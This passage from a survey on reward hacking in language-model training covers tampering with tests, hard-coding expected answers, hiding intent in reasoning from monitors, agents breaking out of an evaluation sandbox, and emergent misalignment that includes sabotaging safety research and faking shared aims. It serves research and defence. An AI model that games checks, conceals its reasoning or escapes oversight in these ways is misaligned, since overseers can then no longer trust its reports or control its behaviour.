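Helff and colleagues' training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the checker between runs. With the original checker, the reward began to diverge from the score on renamed puzzles around step 250. By about step 500, the gap was roughly 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. When the renamed puzzles determined the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This one change to the checker removed the incentive to pass without doing the task, at least for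 this model and this kind of puzzle.

### Cheating learned from a teacher

Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger one before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this step can pass on the stronger model's cheating. The task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change both. The researchers also scored every answer against the original problem, but did not use this score in the training reward.

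Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated. The filter couldn't remove those solutions because the cheating had made them pass.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when training began with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were not among them, but both learned to cheat after first imitating o4-mini's solutions, a small share of which cheated. Their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same solutions and almost never cheated. When the researchers varied the share of cheating examples between 5% and 20% in a set of 2,000, larger shares generally made cheating start earlier.

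The cheating also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues used a model to judge which HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41% after the whole training sequence. The primed Qwen2.5-7B had altered the test in the arithmetic game, but the cheating on HumanEval consisted of writing expected answers into the code. The judge's agreement with people was moderate to substantial, so the increase is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

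Removing the cheating examples before imitation training worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems without cheating, the highest rate of any remedy. This requires a better check than the one that let the examples through, but that check has to run only once. Penalizing detected tampering also worked, and the rate of problems solved without cheating recovered. Telling the model not to tamper reduced hacking too, but with the stricter wording that rate fell to zero.

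*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested another remedy in the same game, a learned reward for behaving like the demonstrations. Hacking was minimal and accuracy almost matched that of a model trained on the true score, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. According to the paper, this method won't always prevent hacking. It can only help if the demonstrations mostly show the desired behavior.

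### From reward hacking to wider misbehavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models trained to hack coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces much broader bad behavior.

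The most reliable remedy tested was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but it doesn't start misbehaving in other situations, probably because a model with permission to hack isn't learning to defy its developers.

The first open reproduction had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to hack, but wider misbehavior varied between models and runs. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

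In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a stronger result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct solution would fail, and told the model about the loopholes. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack exploited the loopholes in nearly every attempt. Their misalignment scores rose as they learned to hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The misalignment evaluations included a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

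Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to describe hacking favorably, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. A model's stated views on hacking are therefore a poor predictor of how training on hackable tasks will affect it.

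The evidence now supports the claim that what Anthropic found can happen, but not that it usually happens when a test can be passed without doing the task. All three teams described the hacks to the models beforehand, in prompts or in training documents. Jose and Stastny also used incorrect tests, so honest work earned no reward. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a policy that occasionally finds a loophole by chance.

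### Six defenses, in order

It makes sense to remove opportunities before trying to detect their use.

**Isolation.** *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model family from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes cutting containers off from the network so that agents can't download a published fix. Developers must then install everything a task needs in advance, or drop the task. Agents can still use whatever is already inside the container, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that the local machine is the only place left to search once the network is blocked. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and METR concluded in August 2026 that their main aim seemed to be understanding the evaluation's scorer.

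**Removing leaked solutions.** Later commits, newer copies of a package and files left over from other tasks can contain the answer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning task environments in advance, then adding rules that block prohibited actions as they occur. A blocked agent gets an explanation and can continue, so one bad command doesn't waste the attempt. Cleaning takes work for every task and can break the software by removing something it needs. Rules based on past hacks miss new ones, and cleaning can't remove a fix that the model memorized.

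**Read-only checkers.** The grader should run outside the agent's reach, on its own copy of the tests, and take from the agent only the files that the task allowed it to change. This uses little computing power and stops most tampering. It can reject honest work if the task requires changes to the test files, and it doesn't stop an agent from copying a solution or writing code to fit tests that it can read.

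Hidden tests catch functions that recognize particular inputs, provided that the hidden inputs differ enough from the visible ones, but a copied solution still passes. Hiding tests also removes some feedback that the agent could have used to correct honest mistakes. If the task description omits a requirement that only a hidden test checks, the agent has no way to discover it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of such precautions, both combined and separately. Thirteen models, none newer than late 2025, worked on multi-step data and programming tasks in an ordinary environment where they could access the grading script and some of its data. A hardened version restricted file access, protected the grader, checked each step and randomized intermediate results. With all these measures, the share of attempts with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction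 of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader and making its input checks stricter reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete legitimately, without adding loopholes, and the exploit rate rose for all thirteen models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, which could be chance, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low hacking rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't carry over to hard ones. Helff and colleagues similarly found that shortcuts were concentrated in the hardest puzzles.

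Reading the record of an attempt is the main way to catch a copied solution, since the finished code looks fine. People or models have to read a great many records, and false alarms penalize honest work. Reviewers can't rely on models to say what they are doing. Among the exploits for which Thaman could see the model's reasoning, 28% came with no explicit rationale. Penalties can make this worse. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a model under stronger training pressure kept hacking but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Records of commands and file accesses are harder to disguise. *IQuest-Q1* describes leaving confirmed hacks out of training, which avoids rewarding them without directly rewarding concealment.

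**Repairing the task.** If a correct solution can't pass, only cheating earns credit. Repair removes this incentive, and Helff and colleagues' renamed puzzles show how well it can work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker before training. This can reveal, for instance, that the checker accepts a printed claim of success as proof that the code works. Repair usually takes more work than the other defenses, because someone must decide what the task was meant to require. It can't help when nobody knows how to state that requirement in a form a program can check.

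Repair comes last in this section because developers often learn which tasks need repair from the hacks that the other defenses expose. But they should fix any known fault in a checker before training starts.

### Can a fixed reward last?

In a survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal present RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking and claim that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi dispute that claim. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as policies grow more capable, and regards reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimizing an imperfect objective for long enough.

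As with formal proofs, the optimistic view is roughly right only for the part of a system that produces the formal verdict. The train checker never got a label wrong, and none of the hacks in this section relied on a compiler or kernel error.

The Qwen Team's claim fits repository tasks well. Lookups still earned reward despite the team's precautions, and the team had to keep adding patterns to the monitor during training. Olmo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than Olmo 3, used shortcuts that the earlier model of the same size did not. But "inevitable" is too strong for the evidence. Six of eight models did not exploit the loophole in Countdown-Code when they trained without the contaminated examples, and Helff and colleagues' corrected checker needed no further changes in 500 steps. A longer run or a stronger policy might have changed either result.

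How easily an agent can pass without doing the task depends mainly on how much of the task the reward leaves out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what people want, and attributes the lasting gap between the two to what the compression loses. Two logical conditions fully specify correct sorting, so a policy that must prove its code meets both, and can't touch the grader, has no gap to exploit, however capable it becomes. Such a reward can still stop being useful once every attempt passes. The Qwen Team counts this as a failure of the reward too, but harder problems fix it. A GitHub issue leaves much more unstated, so a developer who trains on thousands of them should expect to keep revising the tests and the monitor for as long as the policy improves.

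## Tasks that a program can check only in part

A version of `sort_list` can return every list in the correct order and still be bad software. It might run to 400 lines that nobody else can follow, or write each list it receives to a public log. Both versions can pass tests that compare outputs, and both can be proved to meet the two logical conditions. A developer who thinks of the public log can add a test for it, but can't list every such fault in advance.

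Programs can check some part of almost everything people want from software or research:

| What people want | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Naming rules, length of functions | Whether a newcomer can follow it |
| Good design | Forbidden links between modules | Whether the next feature will be easy to add |
| Security | Known weaknesses, crashes on random input | Attacks nobody has thought of |
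| Usefulness | Pages load and buttons respond | Whether anyone wants the product |
| A research question worth asking | The code runs and the results reproduce | Whether the answer matters |
| No harm to others | Use of forbidden files or networks | Harm done through permitted actions |

*The Verification Horizon* notes that a workaround that hides a bug's symptoms can pass the same tests as a repair that removes the cause. A pass-or-fail reward would then be the same for both.

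### Ranking the signals

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rank the signals that can stand in for human judgment. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by execution (tests, compilers and benchmarks), learned judges, and the model's own confidence. In their survey of 1,250 papers, systems improve themselves most convincingly with signals from the top of this ranking. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The tasks also differ, because a problem that has a proof checker usually has an exact definition of success, which would make progress easier with any signal.

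Ding and colleagues use eight tiers. They add physical experiments, which rank below executable tests, and checks against cited sources, which rank above reward models and other models trained to check work. Human experts rank below those trained models, and a language model that gives its opinion ranks last. They also grade each claim separately. In their astronomy example, follow-up observations can confirm that an agent pointed a telescope at the right place, but nothing checks the agent's interpretation of the resulting spectrum, which people may trust because the telescope worked.

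The Qwen Team judges signals by three criteria instead of putting them in one order. *Scalability* is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent it reflects, and *robustness* is whether it stays reliable on varied or adversarial work and under optimization. In the team's view, the common signals each meet two:

| Signal | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
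|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Covers a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

For choosing a reward, the three criteria are more useful than a ranking because they show what a second signal would need to add.

### When the formal target is wrong

Suppose a clinic wants its waiting list sorted by urgency, but the specification requires sorting by arrival time. A proof checker then rejects every correct program, because those sort by urgency, and accepts wrong programs that sort by arrival time, so its $J$ is negative. A model judge that checks for sorting by urgency, but misjudges a fifth of the correct programs and a fifth of the wrong ones, has a $J$ of 0.6.

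The judge is the better signal here, although it ranks two places lower, because training on the proof checker would teach the policy to sort by arrival. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that their ranking holds only for a given target. They describe a failure called *frame lock-in*, in which a system keeps improving against an honest and stable signal after the objective has stopped being worth pursuing. The system's measurements can't reveal this, so someone has to examine the objective from outside the system.

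### Combining checks on parts of a task

Developers can use a program for the parts it can check and a judge for the rest, but how they combine the scores matters. If passing tests and readability each count for half the reward, a readable function that doesn't work scores 0.5, the same as a working function that nobody can read. If any function that fails the tests instead scores 0, readability counts only among functions that work. But on hard tasks every attempt may fail, and GRPO again gets no signal.

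Reporting the scores separately also lets a developer see when test scores rise while readability falls, which a single average would hide. The developer can then change the reward.

### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular task, usually weighted, that a judge assesses one by one. For web pages, the Qwen Team used rubrics averaging 25.9 criteria, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A model judge scored the pages from their source code and screenshots. The team compared the judge's scores with human judgments of eight models' work on 671 tasks.

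The judge ranked the eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 or 0.79, depending on which model did the judging. Assuming no ties, it put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Errors can average out over hundreds of tasks, so a judge may be good enough to rank models yet much less reliable as a reward, where every verdict affects the policy.

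Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training a model on such scores. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and science questions, one with rewards from GPT-4o-mini and the other with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge. A panel of three newer models, not used in training, assessed the answers.

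To find wrong verdicts, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They calculated the share of this new credit, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

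The judges often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug's dose but omitted a warning the rubric also required. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weaker judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

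### When the rubric itself is wrong

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took a model trained on medical questions with the stronger judge and had the panel compare its answers from before and after training. The panel favored the later answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but favored the earlier answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

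The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. A policy can earn most of the reward by adding facts, disclaimers and headings.

The comparison is limited because no doctors compared the answers, each setup had only one training run, and a panel of models may share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading model judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth about two independent votes. But model judges tend to favor long answers, so a preference for the shorter ones is harder to dismiss as bias.

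More accurate verdicts reduced the harm even with these flawed rubrics. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker training judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Accuracy helped because the rubrics were incomplete, whereas the clinic's specification was opposed to what people wanted.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unaided. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores and showed when training with the weak judge had stopped helping. It can't expose a bad rubric, because it only measures progress toward meeting that rubric.

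*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. Rubric Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence did not support any definite answer, yet a response that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. The rubric needed to give credit for saying that the question had no answer.

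### Operating the product

Judges that see only code and screenshots can't check whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. During training, the Qwen Team's policy also raised its reward from such judges by writing longer and longer styling and script code.

In the team's interactive judge, a model reads the rubric and information about the page, then plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens. Another model then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the rubric.

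Training with this judge as the reward led to higher test scores than training with either static judge, and code length stayed stable. The team also used the judge to select training examples from four attempts per task. Further training on the selected attempts raised a model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on an automatic benchmark. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the judge's selection, because the published comparison doesn't include a model trained on randomly selected attempts.

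Planning every action in advance saves computing power, but the judge then can't investigate something odd that appears halfway through. A policy could also learn to build only the features that the usual actions reach. Having people test a sample of pages for longer would catch some of this.

For whole software projects, the team used an agent that reads the specification, writes its own tests and scores the result. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired the program before grading it or excused test failures. After several rounds of better instructions, the agent's top choice among up to four candidates matched the hidden tests' top choice 67% of the time, up from 58%. Adding more rules lowered this to 60%.

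Training on 9,139 attempts that the agent approved gave a final score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random attempts. Training on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8, so selection mainly reduced the computing needed. The team measured the agent's accuracy against each project's existing tests, so the results provide little evidence of how well it judges design or other qualities those tests omit.

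### Using people's reactions

Users' replies contain evidence of whether they got what they wanted. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of its company's senior engineers working with a coding assistant. A model classified the engineers' replies, excluding their opening requests, as about 77% neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. The engineers complained when something went wrong but usually moved on to the next request when it went right.

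The team trained a model to raise the probability of responses that users approved of, lower the probability of those they complained about, and imitate the rest. At its best checkpoint, the model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated every response equally. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. Simply leaving out the responses that users disliked made results worse, probably because those responses still contained much useful work.

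The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers. Users can reasonably judge whether the assistant understood a request, but they can't react to a security hole they haven't noticed, and people harmed by a product may never talk to the assistant that built it. A model judge also has to interpret each user's reply to produce the signal. A company that trained on user approval alone could end up with an assistant that is good at convincing users its work is finished, whether or not it is.

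### Research judged by the people who asked the question

Research shows that the parts of a task a program can check can be a poor guide to the whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

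The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. The researchers had to fix a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

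A program could have confirmed that the code ran and the results reproduced, but not that the experiments were worth running. One agent also committed an access token, a kind of password, to its code repository, and the checks on its results would not have revealed this.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the agent software probably wasn't the main cause. But two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach. The researchers acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews, but the agent's paper and detailed logs for one project remain private.

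Ordinary peer review would have avoided some of these biases, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues' graders had spent months on the same questions, so their judgment is better informed but much harder to scale.

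A program can partly check how well a model judges proposed research questions. Chen and colleagues' survey describes SoundnessBench, which compares models' assessments of 1,099 research proposals with reviewers' scores. All twelve models tested were too optimistic. A model that matched the reviewers would still only be assessing questions it was given. Noticing a better question, or seeing that an old one no longer matters, happens before any of the signals in the ranking can be applied.

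### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious response is to extend proofs to cover harm to others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

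For software that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin and food. The specification might limit the chance of blood sugar falling to a dangerous level, and the verifier would have to prove that the software keeps the risk within that limit.

If the patient takes a drug that the equations leave out, the proof remains valid but the patient may still be harmed. This is the main objection to the proposal, and it is stronger for systems with wider effects than a pump, which affects one body. A general-purpose assistant affects people whose behavior nobody can write down as equations. A learned world model doesn't remove the problem, because, as Ding and colleagues point out, learned simulators can be confidently wrong outside the conditions they were trained on, and their confidence scores don't reveal the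 error.

The specification is similarly difficult to write, because "do no harm" is not a mathematical condition and a list of particular harms will omit some, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics did. Proving much about a large neural network is also hard, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers.

The proposal has partial answers to each objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the proof has to hold across a range of possible patients. The system can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch to a simpler controller when they diverge. The specification can cover a few severe harms without describing everything people value. And a proof can apply to each proposed action, or to a small program that blocks dangerous ones, so nobody has to verify the whole network. These methods all work better when the system has a narrow job and a limited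 set of actions.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. By 2026, writing and checking proofs had become much easier. Agents could verify complete software projects, and OpenAI reported formalizing a long mathematical argument in hours. That progress helps mainly with the third component. A guarantee of this kind is most believable for circuits, machines and control systems where engineers already have good models and precise limits. For an assistant that acts freely among people, the hardest work is still to supply a trustworthy model of the world and specify which effects on it are acceptable, and better provers don't do that.

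## Why a system's own assessment is weak evidence of improvement

When no program can check a piece of work and people are too slow to check it, the easiest judge to use is the model that did the work. In *self-rewarding* training, a model answers a question, judges its own answer without an answer key, and learns from that judgment. If judging is easier than answering, as it is with sudoku, the model could keep training itself without human labels.

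A model that grades a worked solution to a word problem can approve it because it looks right, without checking each step. Training on such verdicts would favor answers that look right, even if they are wrong.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what this kind of training teaches. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged each answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Researchers call this self-play because the same model writes and judges the answers. Zhou checked whether the answers were improving by comparing them with an answer key that was not used in training.

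Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its own answers to 1,319 test questions, and its accuracy on those questions was 20.9%. After training, it accepted 93.8% and its accuracy was 20.2%, averaged over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't rise measurably.

The model might have become a more lenient judge. To rule this out, Zhou had the untrained model judge answers to a sample of 128 questions, generated before and after training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, despite their faulty arithmetic.

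A control run kept the same training method and data but used the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. With the model's own verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The inflated acceptance therefore came from using the model's verdicts as the reward.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

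Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the judge's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. As with any checker's pass rate, the judge accepts a share $c(1-b) + (1-c)a$ of all answers, and subtracting $c$ gives the gap between what it reports and the truth:

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)\,a - c\,b$$

The gap grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. Before training, Zhou's model had $c = 0.209$, $a = 0.651$ and $b = 0.036$. The formula gives 0.515 - 0.008 = 0.507, which matches the difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. Training then raised $a$ above 0.9 and left $c$ almost unchanged.

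Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-c$. Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but no experiment could contradict it, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Experiments can show how close training gets to the ceiling:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
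| 8B, word problems, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, related word problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | -4.1 points |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's usual reasoning and making it answer in a fixed format. The 73.5-point gap therefore does not predict the gap for a model that reasons normally about problems it can mostly solve. But developers have little reason to train on such problems, since a group of attempts that all pass provides no training signal. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, accuracy is low even without these restrictions.

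Zhou found a large gap there too, without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems. About 27% of the programs passed hidden tests, but the model accepted about 47%, a gap of 20 points. When Zhou kept only one of the model's top-rated programs for each problem, 29% passed, but the gap grew to 59 points.

### Other judges and stronger judges

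A second opinion seems an obvious remedy. Zhou had other models judge the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from before and after self-play:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| The first three, if all must accept | 44% | 55% |

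Only the first judge was used in training, so the policy can't have learned the others' quirks. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, and models largely agree on what looks plausible. If so, adding more judges of the same kind helps little. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three model families accepted, the share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

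This doesn't happen in every run. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge under the same training recipe, acceptance rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level or fell slightly in the other two.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether stronger judges are harder to hack. Wang used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The rewards came from separate, frozen judges that had no answer key. The policies wrote out their working, and a judge accepted one answer in which the policy correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

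The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. No pairing gained more than four points in average accuracy on unseen problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller policy rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended at its starting level.

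Stronger judges were thus less likely to accept wrong answers, though a judge's size alone doesn't predict this well. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different families, lost between 37% and 85% of their initial ability to reject the smaller policy's wrong answers. With only 12 pairings, Wang also can't separate the effect of a judge's skill from that of its lead over the policy. Even training on the answer key gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, while it raised the larger one's accuracy by 5.4 points. The judges may therefore not be why the smaller policy failed to improve, but they are probably why its accuracy fell so far.

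### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. This cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted to 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. The 1.2% figure comes from 128 questions and probably represents a single mistake. On all 1,319 test questions, a version that hid the policy's answer from the judge also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of correct ones.

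A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that Zhou had merely told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many wrong answers, so it can't have been working independently of the answer it was judging.

As a training reward, the independent answer produced no false positives among about 380 wrong answers. It stopped the model from learning to produce wrong answers that its judge would accept, but accuracy stayed flat.

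The experimental conditions were also unusually favorable to the remedy. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, but only about 20% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. If the policy could reason as well as the judge, the two would be wrong about equally often, and often in the same way. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to an answer first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but widened it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires a final answer short enough to compare.

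### Rewarding agreement

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own rewards agreement. Other methods reward agreement among the policy's own rollouts by treating the most common answer in a group as correct and rewarding every rollout that gives it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies this majority-vote reward and several others that measure a model's confidence in its own output.

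Suppose 40% of a policy's rollouts give the answer 12 and 35% give 15, which is correct. In an idealized update, the share $p$ giving the majority answer becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. With $\beta = 1$, the share answering 12 rises from 40% to 64%, then to 83%, and approaches 100%. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. The policy becomes more certain of whatever it already preferred, which helps if the preferred answer is right and otherwise eliminates the correct one.

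He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, the majority-vote reward worked as well as the answer key. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned the settings of five such rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable setting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward for the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every added word lowers that probability. Rewards for certainty about each word led to repetition.

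The early success has a statistical explanation. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong rollouts disagreed with the majority and with one another, so they correctly earned nothing. This protection disappears as training brings the rollouts into agreement.

The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did when trained on 512 or more. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose even when He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model can't have learned correct answers from those rewards. The researchers think it also became more certain on other problems, where its preferred answer was right. As with random rewards, a better score is then weak evidence that the reward was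 accurate.

Averages can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite results from three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

A small amount of outside checking helps a great deal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer earned a reward only if a Lean proof confirmed it, and one model's average score came within 0.2 points of the score from training on the answer key. In another, obtaining correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

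In work by He and colleagues, a model that judged its own solutions in the arithmetic game Countdown did improve steadily. One model's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Its verdicts were probably accurate enough because checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic. A few lines of code can do this check without error, so developers have little reason to rely on the model's judgment.

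### Ten rounds of self-critique

Self-assessment also guides models outside training, when a user or a program asks them to review and improve their work. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from 2024 revise their answers ten times, in 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. In half the sequences, the models saw only their previous answer. In the rest, they also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

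Without the outside check, the models altered less and less text, with 55% less altered in rounds six and seven than in the first two. Their accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly. After the outside check, the amount of text they altered rose by 28%.

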